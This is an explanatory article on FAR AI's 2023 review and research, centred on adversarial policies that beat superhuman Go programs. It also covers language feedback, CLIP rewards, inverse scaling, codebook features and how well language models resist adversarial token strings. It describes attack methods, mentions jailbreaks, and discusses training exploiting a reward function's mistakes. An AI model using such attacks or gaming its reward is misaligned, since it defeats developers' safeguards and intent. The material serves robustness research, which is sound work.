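# "What's new at FAR AI": the December 2023 review of FAR AI's research, coworking space, workshops and plans

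## What is the post, and what was FAR AI when it was written?

FAR AI is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In December 2023, when FAR AI was seventeen months old, its chief executive, Adam Gleave, and his colleague Euan McLean published *What's New at FAR.AI* ("the review"), a short account of what it had done so far. The review covers research, a coworking space and workshops, and ends by asking readers to apply for jobs, propose collaborations or give money. Its figures on FAR AI's achievements come from FAR AI itself.

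The review is dated 1 December 2023 on FAR AI's website. Three days later it appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate on AI safety takes place, on its sister site the AI Alignment Forum, and on the EA Forum, the message board of the effective altruism movement. It drew mild approval and no comments on the EA Forum or LessWrong. The EA Forum's page on the organisation, *FAR AI*, shows 68 points from readers' votes, and GreaterWrong (2023), an alternative front end to LessWrong, shows 41. A post from the same day about briefing congressional staffers on AI risk drew 312 points and 25 comments. A little over an hour after the review, Gleave and McLean posted a companion piece with the research detail, *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023), which received 18 points on LessWrong and 14 on the EA Forum.

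The text now on FAR AI's site differs from the forum version. In the forum version of *What's new at FAR AI*, Gleave (2023) wrote that FAR AI would "soon be hosting" a workshop in New Orleans for over 140 researchers. The site version is still dated 1 December but describes the workshop as already held. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024) reports that it took place on 10 and 11 December with 149 participants, so FAR AI must have edited the page afterwards.

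The edits look minor, mostly changes to tense and the spelling of names, but they obscure an oddity in one of the headline figures. A week before the New Orleans workshop opened, the forum version already credited FAR AI with events for more than 160 machine-learning researchers. According to the site version, about 150 people attended FAR AI's two workshops in 2023, nearly all of them in New Orleans. The figure of 160 therefore seems to have included many people who had not yet attended an event.

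### From a lending service to a research organisation

FAR AI began as the Fund for Alignment Research. ("Alignment" is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend.) GreaterWrong lists its launch post, *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research*, under 6 July 2022. Four early-career researchers led the fund: Ethan Perez, who had recently finished a PhD at New York University; Gleave and Scott Emmons, PhD candidates at UC Berkeley; and Claudia Shi, a PhD candidate at Columbia.

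The founders had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no way to hire them. They proposed a fund, more modest than a research institute, that would recruit, train and manage engineers to work on other people's projects. They called this "a technical team as a service". Researchers would pay nothing at first. In practice, the early beneficiaries were mainly the fund's four leaders, along with two university labs on a trial basis.

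The fund was also not a separate legal entity at first. For most of 2022 it ran as a project of an established charity, the Players Philanthropy Fund, and it incorporated as a non-profit that October, according to FAR AI's disclosure page, *We are committed to transparency*. So "founded in July 2022" refers to the public launch.

By December 2023 FAR AI had turned into something closer to a laboratory. Gleave and McLean call it an "incubator and accelerator" of AI safety research and write that it does most of its work in-house. Their headline figures, besides the events, are 12 full-time staff, 13 academic papers and a coworking space with 40 members. Twelve is a rounded number. Further down, the review gives 11.5 full-time equivalents, made up as follows:

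| Role | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Heads (Gleave as chief executive, Karl Berzins as chief operating officer) | 2 |
| Technical staff | 5 |
| Operations | 3 |
| Communications | 1.5 |

Fewer than half of these people were researchers, or just over half if Gleave counts as one. The rest handled operations and the organisation's two other lines of work.

FAR Labs, FAR AI's coworking space, opened in downtown Berkeley in March 2023. It rents desks and meeting rooms to people working on AI safety, and provides them with meals and seminars. FAR AI shared the space with the research group AI Impacts and MATS, a programme in which experienced mentors train newcomers to the field.

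The other was field-building, which means bringing more people into a research area and connecting them with one another. FAR AI did this mostly through workshops for machine-learning researchers, who know how to build AI systems but may never have worked on making them safe. It also helped make teaching material for a wider public.

Gleave and McLean write that they would like to develop more research agendas, but their researchers and engineers have limited time, so FAR AI gives other groups a place to work. It also tries to enlarge the field because they consider it small relative to the problem.

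### The three research areas

FAR AI sorted its own research under three headings: robustness, value alignment and model evaluation.

Robustness is how well a system performs on the worst inputs an opponent can find, rather than on average. An image classifier may be right 99 times in 100 and still fail whenever somebody alters a picture in a particular way. Researchers call an input altered like this an adversarial example. The chatbot equivalent is a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. FAR AI wanted a theory that would let developers work out in advance how much adversarial training (training a system on attacks against it so that it learns to resist them) a given use requires. The research update compares this to bridge building, where civil engineers estimate the stress on each part, add a safety margin and choose materials to match.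 AI developers have no such calculation, so they train a model and then test it to find its failures. FAR AI's best-known result in this area was an attack that beat Go programs far stronger than any human player.

Work on value alignment starts from the reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. Developers train a system to maximise this score, and if the rule is good, the system learns to do what people want. Nobody can write such a rule by hand for a realistic task, such as summarising a news article, because it would have to define a good summary in numbers. Developers therefore have a model learn the rule from human judgments, and the makers of GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading language models of 2023, used versions of this procedure. Small errors in the learned rule can lead to dangerous behaviour, and human judgments are slow to collect. FAR AI looked for ways to get more information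 from each judgment, for instance by letting people explain in words what was wrong with an answer.

Model evaluation means testing whether a finished model is safe. FAR AI pursued both black-box and white-box methods. In black-box testing, the tester supplies inputs and studies only the outputs. White-box methods, also known as interpretability, examine the computations inside the model. Black-box tests are the natural way to find a failure, but they don't show why it happened. White-box methods might, though they are much harder to carry out.

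### The case for a portfolio

Most of the review is a list of activities, but it contains one strategic argument, and the organisation's shape depends on it. Spelled out, with one premise that Gleave and McLean leave unstated, it goes like this:

1. Some promising lines of safety research need more people and computing power than a single academic or independent researcher can muster.
2. Companies will not take them up, because they do not fit the companies' interests.
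3. Nobody knows in advance which of them will work. (This is the unstated premise.)
4. One organisation should therefore try several of them on a modest scale and then put its resources behind the ones that do best.

Gleave and McLean contrast FAR AI's approach with that of other AI safety labs, which they say bet on a single direction. This slightly oversimplifies the contrast, but Labenz, an outsider, saw the same difference. Introducing Gleave on his podcast in 2025, in *Full-Stack AI Safety*, he called FAR AI's approach somewhat unusual in a field where most organisations concentrate on "one or a few" agendas.

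FAR AI has given two versions of its claim about companies. In the review, the neglected agendas are "not aligned with the interests of for-profit organizations". In the research update, they are only too early-stage to interest most companies. The notes to an October 2023 interview with Gleave, Pour's *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave (CEO, FAR AI)*, also give the milder version, describing research that costs too much for academia and is "not ready for commercialisation".

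The two versions imply different jobs for FAR AI. If an agenda is only too young, FAR AI can develop it for a few years and then hand it to a company with a far larger budget. Something similar happened with training on human feedback, an alignment method that became a standard step in making commercial chatbots. If companies will never have a reason to want the work, FAR AI or its donors must pay for all of it, and the cost rises just as the research begins to succeed. The word "incubator" suits the first case much better, but the review does not make clear which case was meant.

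The unstated premise appears in *What is FAR AI's research agenda?*, a secondhand summary of FAR AI's strategy that describes a "hits-based approach". FAR AI expects a few of its agendas to matter a great deal and others to achieve little, and it plans to move resources from the weak ones to the strong. Venture investors reason the same way. On this view, failed projects are normal, and a portfolio with no failures would suggest that FAR AI was choosing too cautiously.

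But a strategy of this kind needs some way of telling successful agendas from unsuccessful ones, and Gleave and McLean offer none. They do not define "promise", and neither of their posts names an agenda that FAR AI had dropped. FAR AI had at least one candidate to drop, its search for inverse scaling, meaning tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. According to the research update, its researchers found only a limited number of examples, which is good news about AI and a fair reason to stop looking. Gleave and McLean still cite inverse scaling in the review as an example of a current focus.

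### Could five people do it?

With five technical staff across three research areas, FAR AI had fewer than two people per area. It is hard to see how a group that size could both explore widely and, in the review's words, execute agendas "at scale".

Part of the answer is that FAR AI did not rely on those five alone. Gleave and McLean acknowledge "a wide network of collaborators and research advisors", and the research update gives some idea of how much the work depended on it. The update names twelve people who led or carried out projects. Leaving out Gleave, that is eleven people for five posts, so at least six were outside collaborators, temporary staff or people who had already left. Emmons, who led a project on moral judgments in language models, had been a Berkeley PhD candidate when the fund launched. Some of the others may well have been on FAR AI's payroll for a time, since the launch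 post offered research engineers contracts of six to twelve months. Even so, the credits cast some doubt on the statement that FAR AI did most of its work in-house.

Much of the portfolio's breadth came from interests that the four founders brought with them. It owed less to the kind of search across the field for neglected ideas that the review's language of rapid exploration suggests. The review illustrates its three areas with four examples: attacks on Go programs, training from language feedback, inverse scaling, and codebook features (a technique for making a network's inner workings easier to read). The first three are already in the launch post of July 2022. By then the founders had developed a method for learning from language feedback and opened a competition on inverse scaling, and they were hiring engineers to look for weaknesses in KataGo, the Go program that FAR AI went on to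 attack. Building on existing interests was an easy and sensible way for a new organisation to get variety, but it is weak evidence that FAR AI could find and test new agendas quickly.

FAR AI worked "at scale" compared with a lone PhD student, but it was tiny compared with an AI company. It had engineers, an operations team and its own computing cluster, codenamed flamingo. Its total spending in 2023, including the coworking space and events, was $2.8 million, according to Kindora's *FAR AI INC*, a summary of its tax filing. The research update compares the cost of training a large general-purpose model with the cost of building a bridge. FAR AI could take a project somewhat further than one academic could, as long as the project did not require training such a model from scratch.

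FAR AI could not do that for three areas at once, and by late 2023 it does not appear to have been trying to. The research update describes four current projects. Three concern robustness: finding a defence against the Go attack, working out why the attack succeeds, and measuring how robustness changes as language models grow. The fourth is an early study of how neural networks learn to plan. Under value alignment, the update lists finished papers and a statement of aims, but no current project.

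## How did FAR AI beat superhuman Go programs, and could the weakness be repaired?

FAR AI attacked a Go program because of a worry about alignment. Most plans for aligning a powerful AI system rely on other AI systems to train or check it. The simplest example is a learned reward function, which scores the main system's outputs. In the March 2023 essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave argued that these helper systems are the weak point. If a reward function mistakenly gives some bad outputs excellent scores, training will tend to find them because it searches for high scores. This already happens with language models, whose reward functions give high scores to some kinds of gibberish, so developers have to add a penalty that stops the model from drifting towards it.

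Gleave's subjective guess was that there was only a 20% chance of solving robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance of solving it afterwards, and a 35% chance of never solving it. Many people in AI safety expected the problem to go away by itself, because more capable systems make fewer mistakes and might also make fewer of the mistakes an opponent can provoke. Gleave thought this view had some merit. Training on large general datasets does make image classifiers harder to fool, and perhaps the systems of 2023 were exploitable because they were still not very intelligent.

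Go was a good place to test the optimistic view that capability brings robustness, because it should do so in Go if it does anywhere. The best programs already played far better than any human, trained entirely on games against an opponent trying to win, and looked ahead before each move.

### Training an opponent for one program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

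KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, has a neural network that mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A search then tries out promising moves and runs the network on the positions that follow. Players measure the search in visits, the number of positions it examines before each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself and training the network to predict the moves the search picked. In theory, an idealised version of this process ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

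In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) changed the training method to produce an adversarial policy, a player trained to make one particular opponent fail. Their adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game.

They also changed the search. A program that trains against itself can assume that its opponent would choose the moves it would choose. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. When it was the adversary's turn in an imagined position *x*, the search followed the move *c* with the highest value of

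V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimated chance of winning after the move, π(c) is the probability that the adversary's network gives it, and α is a constant. S is the number of positions examined beyond a given point, excluding those where the game is unfinished and it is KataGo's turn. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves the search has barely tried. On KataGo's turns, the search drew a move at random from the probabilities in KataGo's network instead of using the formula.

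To do this, the attacker must be able to run a copy of KataGo but doesn't need to see its weights. Anyone attacking an open-source or commercial program could have that access. The prediction leaves out KataGo's search, so it underestimates how well KataGo plays when it looks ahead. Wang and colleagues also tried simulating the full search, but this multiplied the computation by the number of visits KataGo used.

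An untrained adversary would lose almost every game to a fully trained KataGo and learn very slowly, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early version from KataGo's public training history. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they moved it on to a stronger version, and later they also raised the number of visits.

### Winning by passing

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of the time when KataGo played without search. At that setting, KataGo is about as good as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

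The adversary won by securing one corner and scattering stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed when it had apparently won, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the rules used, an area counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones, so the adversary scored its corner while KataGo scored nothing for the large area.

Go players objected that this was a scoring trick, since two humans would agree that the stray stones were doomed, remove them and declare KataGo the winner. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained on these computer rules, and that they had configured it to use them and switched off its optional features for human-style scoring. KataGo did lose under its own rules, but the failure is shallow. According to Gleave's essay, KataGo could defeat this adversary by searching just 32 positions a move.

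Wang and colleagues fixed this weakness by hand, adding code that prevents KataGo from passing until passing can no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. When they repeated the whole attack on the patched version, they found a much deeper fault.

### Winning with a ring of stones

The second adversary leads KataGo into building a large group that loops back on itself, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. This ring surrounds a small group of the adversary's stones, while more of the adversary's stones gradually close in from outside. A human player would notice that the ring was running out of empty points next to it and rescue it, but KataGo plays elsewhere. KataGo puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the entire ring.

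More search did not fix the weakness. With 4,096 visits a move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players, the patched program lost 1,007 of 1,052 games to the adversary. The original version did no better, so the patch did not cause the losses. Even at ten million visits, when a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. The true rate could be anywhere from roughly 58% to 84%, but any figure in that range is bad for a program playing at that level. This adversary took far more computing power to train than the first one, about 14% of what was used to train KataGo.

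The adversary's wins over KataGo must come from a weakness specific to KataGo rather than from greater skill at Go. When Wang and colleagues put the adversary online, human amateurs beat it. KataGo beats professionals, so if skill at Go were a single number, amateurs would have to rank above professionals. The results instead form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that such loops should become rarer in Go as players get stronger.

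Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are also superhuman. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, and its search was predicting KataGo's replies rather than those of the program it was playing. Meanwhile, researchers at DeepMind had used a similar method against their own copy of AlphaZero, the system that KataGo's design builds on, and won 65% of games when that copy used 800 visits.

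Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, then studied the adversary's games and learned to play the attack by hand. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection with the team. Pelrine won even after giving the bot a handicap of nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players later used the attack on several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt, whose code is not public. An attacker can therefore find an exploit in an open program and use it against a closed one.

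### Why does a ring confuse the network?

Wu gives part of the explanation in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate holes, called eyes, that the opponent can't fill. Some holes only look like eyes. As a rule of thumb, an eye is usually false if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonally next to it. This rule breaks down when a group forms a loop, because stones that look cut off from each other are connected around the loop. People find this odd at first but soon learn it. Loops are very rare in KataGo's training games, so the network applies patterns that work for ordinary groups to loops, where they fail.

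Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on two boards that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and the other with a broken one. The activity was fairly similar up to the 25th layer, but a few channels differed sharply at the 26th. A later KataGo network that had trained on rings differed from the original in the same channels. These channels are a likely location for the fault, but the comparisons don't show what the network computes there. Wu's account is the more informative of the two, but neither he nor the other researchers can fully explain why neural networks make this mistake.

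### Three defences

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post from the early debate, laid out two possibilities. KataGo might almost have the right concepts, with one or two bugs that some adversarial training could fix. Or it might have so many such errors that somebody could always train a new adversary, however many KataGo's developers fixed.

Wu had begun repairing KataGo in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu, writing as lightvector, warned that the new network was "probably still quite exploitable". It had improved mainly on positions close to the final capture, and an attacker could make the loss inevitable much earlier. Wang and colleagues confirmed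 the problem by training their adversary further until it won 47% of 400 games against a repaired network at 4,096 visits.

In the December 2023 research update, Gleave and McLean planned to try two stronger remedies: repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested both, along with newer versions of Wu's repair. Short of perfect play, they wanted a program that does not lose through blunders a human would avoid, and that an attacker cannot beat with little computation.

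For the repeated rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. They did this nine times. In each round of defence, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to keep it good at normal Go.

The third defence tested Wu's suspicion that the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. He thought such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. A vision transformer can relate any two points on the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch on its own games until it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits a move.

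All three defences failed against newly trained attackers:

| Defended program | Attacker | Visits by defended program | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
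| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

After further training, the old ring attack went from winning no games against Wu's repair to winning 92%. This training used 8% as much computing power as the defence, and the attack's strategy hardly changed. The results in the table are lower because KataGo was searching more deeply in those games.

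The gift attack was new. KataGo needlessly gives the adversary two stones in a position where it needs to capture one stone back. Go forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, and here that rule blocks the recapture, so a group of the adversary's that had looked dead survives. The attack works even though KataGo trained with this rule and its network receives a marker for the forbidden moves. The gift attack is the less serious of the two because it is much less effective when KataGo searches more.

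The transformer result counts against the theory that convolution causes the weakness. The original adversary had never played a transformer, yet without retraining it won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause instead. A program that trains only against itself may rarely encounter the positions that would expose its weaknesses. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would withstand the attack.

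### How bad is the result?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, and most of the results in the table support this. After nine rounds of training on ring attacks, KataGo could still be beaten by a slightly different arrangement of stones inside the ring. It had not learned the general idea of a ring, which an amateur can learn from a few examples.

The defences did help, though. After nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier adversary in the series, and the fresh one made almost no headway once KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which the original KataGo had lost over 95% of its games. Defending against any fixed attack also took little computing power. Within the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender, so a developer who already has a strong program needs far less computing power for each repair than an attacker needs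 for each new exploit. The attackers' percentages look low because they are measured against all the computing power ever used on KataGo, including its original training. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust.

Which reading matters more depends on the threat. If the danger is strangers copying a published exploit, simple repairs help a lot. Gleave's essay was about a different danger, in which the attacker is the training process itself. Because that process keeps adapting, success against fixed attacks offers little reassurance. But the KataGo in these experiments was frozen while its attackers learned, whereas a reward function can keep learning from human corrections during training, at least as long as the humans notice that something is wrong. The experiments did not test a defender that keeps learning, which Tseng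 and colleagues list among the ideas still to try. The result also doesn't settle whether the same problem exists outside Go, which is why FAR AI also measured how robustness changes as language models grow.

### The weakness since 2024

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. The training log kept by KataGo's developers records strong new networks in March and April 2026 but contains nothing about rings. Later that year KataGo also adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, promises "fewer misreads in complicated fights" in its note *Transformers are here* but gives no results against ring attacks. Given the experiment with the vision transformer, there is little reason to assume that the new design fixes the problem.

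Combining convolutional and transformer layers in one network may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that such a network cut the ring attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. That test used 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so it measured resistance to an old attack. KataGo had already passed similar tests and then lost to retrained adversaries.

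In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples of them. But Wu considers the weakness "still unsolved" as a research problem. Rings vary in size, in the eyes they contain and in the groups they are fighting, and there are too many combinations to cover by adding examples.

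A match in July 2026 shows how much ordinary strength and robustness still differ. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move, according to a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin won that game by playing safe and protecting the lead. Pelrine, a far weaker player, had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it a head start of nine stones.

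The following month Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by "playing dumb", even when they give the program nine stones. The report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), does not name the ring attack, but the description fits, since researchers first used a very weak program to beat a strong one and then found that humans could do the same. Ke gave no game records, so his remark is only weak evidence about 2026 networks.

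## What else was FAR AI researching, and what came of it?

Besides the Go attacks, *What's New at FAR.AI* names three research projects: training from language feedback, inverse scaling and codebook features. All three had already led to papers. The research update describes these three projects, several smaller ones and three plans for later work.

### Training a model on written criticism

Developers usually collect human judgments of a chatbot by showing people two answers and asking which is better. Each choice reveals little because it doesn't show what was wrong with the worse answer. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tried written criticism instead in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*. Perez, one of FAR AI's founders, worked on the project at New York University a few months before the fund launched.

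In their method, a language model summarises a Reddit post and a person writes down what is wrong with the summary. The model then produces 20 revisions. A program converts the criticism and the revisions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the revision closest to the criticism. Finally, the researchers fine-tune a model (train it a little further) on the chosen revisions so that it writes better summaries at the first attempt. The model learns by imitating improved summaries, so the method doesn't need a reward function, although the research update describes it as learning one.

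After GPT-3 was trained on 100 of these revisions, human evaluators preferred its summaries to those written by the Reddit users 51% of the time. The research update still gave the figure of 100 samples in November 2023, although *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a larger experiment that cast doubt on it.

The researchers had written the first 100 criticisms themselves, but this time they hired annotators, who criticised 5,000 summaries. A model trained using 100 of the new criticisms did worse than the off-the-shelf model that had written the first drafts. Picking the revision most similar to the criticism was also no better than picking one at random. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that their own criticisms had mostly described what a good summary should contain, so good revisions resembled them, whereas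 the annotators' criticisms were more varied. They switched to asking a language model whether each revision had addressed the criticism.

With all 5,000 samples, evaluators preferred the model's summaries to human ones 31.3% of the time. That is lower than the earlier 51%, but the human summaries were much better this time, because annotators had written them for the purpose. A model trained directly on those human summaries scored 28.9%. The researchers reached 50.8% only by using comparisons again, training a second model on them to choose the best of 64 summaries.

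Much of the gain came from having a second try rather than from the criticism itself. Evaluators preferred a revision to the first draft 63.9% of the time when the model had seen the criticism, and 59.4% of the time when it had only been asked to improve its work.

The idea did catch on, but with a language model instead of a person writing the criticism. Scheurer and colleagues cite Anthropic's "constitutional AI" of late 2022, which works this way, as a later use of their method. That resembles the handover to a company described in the research update, although this project began before FAR AI did.

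### Turning a sentence into a reward

A robot can't learn from revised summaries, but it can learn from a score. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, obtained the score from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP has one encoder for text and another for images. Both produce lists of numbers, or vectors, and a picture's vector points in nearly the same direction as that of a sentence describing it. For a task description *l* and a camera image ψ(s) of the robot in state *s*, the reward is

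R(s) = CLIP_L(l) · CLIP_I(ψ(s)) / (‖CLIP_L(l)‖ ‖CLIP_I(ψ(s))‖)

CLIP_L and CLIP_I are the text and image encoders. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the reward rises as the picture matches the sentence more closely. The robot then learns by trial and error to increase the reward. Nobody has to judge the robot's attempts during training or write a reward function by hand.

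Rocamonde and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid with prompts such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The robot learned five of eight tasks perfectly, including the splits and the lotus position. It managed "hands on hips" in 64% of attempts, and never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. One of the researchers judged the attempts, counting each as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time.

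The robot knelt in every attempt with the largest public CLIP model, but never with three smaller versions. The reward's agreement with human labels improved smoothly with model size, so this sudden success would have been hard to predict. Replacing the simulator's original graphics with more realistic textures raised the success rate for kneeling from 36% to 91%.

These results give some support to the idea that better models will bring better reward functions. They are less informative about Gleave's worry that training will find a reward function's mistakes. The humanoid optimised against CLIP without finding a disastrous loophole in the tasks it learned, but a pose is easy to check by eye. Rocamonde and colleagues left a proper test under heavier optimisation to future work. Two months later, *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) extended the approach, using an off-the-shelf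 CLIP model to train a single agent on thousands of goals expressed in language.

### Tasks on which bigger models do worse

Language models generally improve as developers make them larger and train them on more data. A task that they get worse at would be a warning, because the problem should grow as AI advances. For *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find such tasks, with a $250,000 prize pool. They tested entries on models that contestants couldn't access, and had people confirm that the intended answers were right.

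In one winning task, the model had to repeat a sentence containing a typo. Small models usually copied the typo, while larger ones tended to correct it. Another task gave ten examples of bets, in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, and then asked about a bad bet that happened to win. Larger models followed the accidental pattern and answered that the bet was good. Small models guessed because they had not picked up the pattern.

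The contest drew 99 entries. McKenzie and colleagues awarded 11 third prizes but no second or grand prize, mainly because no entry convincingly showed that the failure would matter in real use.

Most of those 11 trends did not continue in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the tasks on PaLM, a Google model trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. Performance on six tasks fell and then rose again as the models grew. On four it kept falling, and on one it improved throughout. Wei and colleagues guess that many of the tasks contain an easier task that resembles the real one, and that small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the easy one, and large models do the real one. Adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the decline on the four tasks where performance had kept falling.

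Even so, the largest PaLM model did no better than the smallest on several of the tasks, and GPT-4 did poorly on one that asks for a new ending to a famous quotation. One trend ran the other way, with performance improving at first and then getting worse. A trend among small models is therefore an unreliable guide to large ones, whether performance is improving or getting worse.

FAR AI's *All Publications* list shows no further work on the contest, but Perez returned to the idea at Anthropic. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied how long a model reasons before it answers, rather than its size. For instance, they asked how many fruits an apple and an orange make, but added irrelevant statistics to the question. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five distractions, DeepSeek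 R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%, but only when it chose its own reasoning length. Part of that drop may therefore occur because the model reasons longer when it is confused, rather than because longer reasoning confuses it. The original contest tasks showed little drop in accuracy with longer reasoning.

FAR AI's other black-box study surveyed the moral beliefs of 28 language models. According to the research update, the models usually chose the common-sense action when the right answer was clear to humans. Some models still expressed firm preferences on dilemmas that divide people, and the preferences differed from model to model.

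### Making networks easier to read

The activity in one layer of a neural network is a long list of numbers, and many pieces of information are mixed together in it. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, forced this activity into a simpler form. They gave each chosen part of the network a codebook, a fixed list of vectors that it learns during fine-tuning. For an activity vector *a*, the network computes the cosine similarity between *a* and every code *c*ᵢ:

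sim(a, cᵢ) = a · cᵢ / (|a| |cᵢ|)

It then discards *a* and passes on the sum of the *k* most similar codes. Each code is either on or off, so a researcher can collect the passages that switch it on and guess what it stands for. The researcher can then test the guess by switching the code on while the model writes. When Tamkin and colleagues activated codes associated with dragons, the model wrote about dragons.

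The codes worked best in an artificial setting where the researchers knew what the network had to represent. The network had to track 100 possible states with 128 neurons in each of the layers they studied. Individual codes identified states with 97.1% precision, compared with 70.5% for the best individual neurons.

Tamkin and colleagues call the cost in performance "modest". On Wikipedia text, these were the results for predicting the next token (a word or part of a word):

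| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebook | 50.5% |
| 410 million parameters, attention codebooks, k = 64 | 48.4% |
| 160 million parameters, no codebook | 46.8% |
| 410 million parameters, attention codebooks, k = 8 | 46.7% |
| 410 million parameters, codebooks on the other main type of layer, k = 100 | 42.5% |

The version they analysed, with *k* = 8, performed about as well as an ordinary model less than half its size. That is a large loss of performance for a company that spends heavily to gain a few points, though it may be acceptable for a research tool. *All Publications* lists no follow-up. Two FAR AI papers from February 2025 are instead about sparse autoencoders, which also describe a layer's activity with a few entries from a learned list but don't change the network.

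The tuned lens, another white-box method, shows how a model's prediction of the next word develops from layer to layer. An earlier technique, the logit lens, applied the model's final decoding step directly to intermediate layers, which often produced nonsense. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) trained a small linear correction for each layer to apply before decoding, which brought the results much closer to the model's final predictions.

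### Do larger language models resist attack better?

The most ambitious plan in the research update was to find scaling laws for robustness, which would let a developer estimate how much computing power an attacker would need to make a given model fail.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues carried out the plan in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) and published a fuller version in 2025. They studied models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. The attacks added a short string of tokens to a text to make the model misclassify it.

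Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, an attack fooled the smallest model almost every time but a model with 12 billion parameters less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Adversarial training was far more effective. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power overall because each example took more to process. They were also more robust when the attacker moved the string to a slightly different place in the text, though no model was reliably robust when the string came at the beginning.

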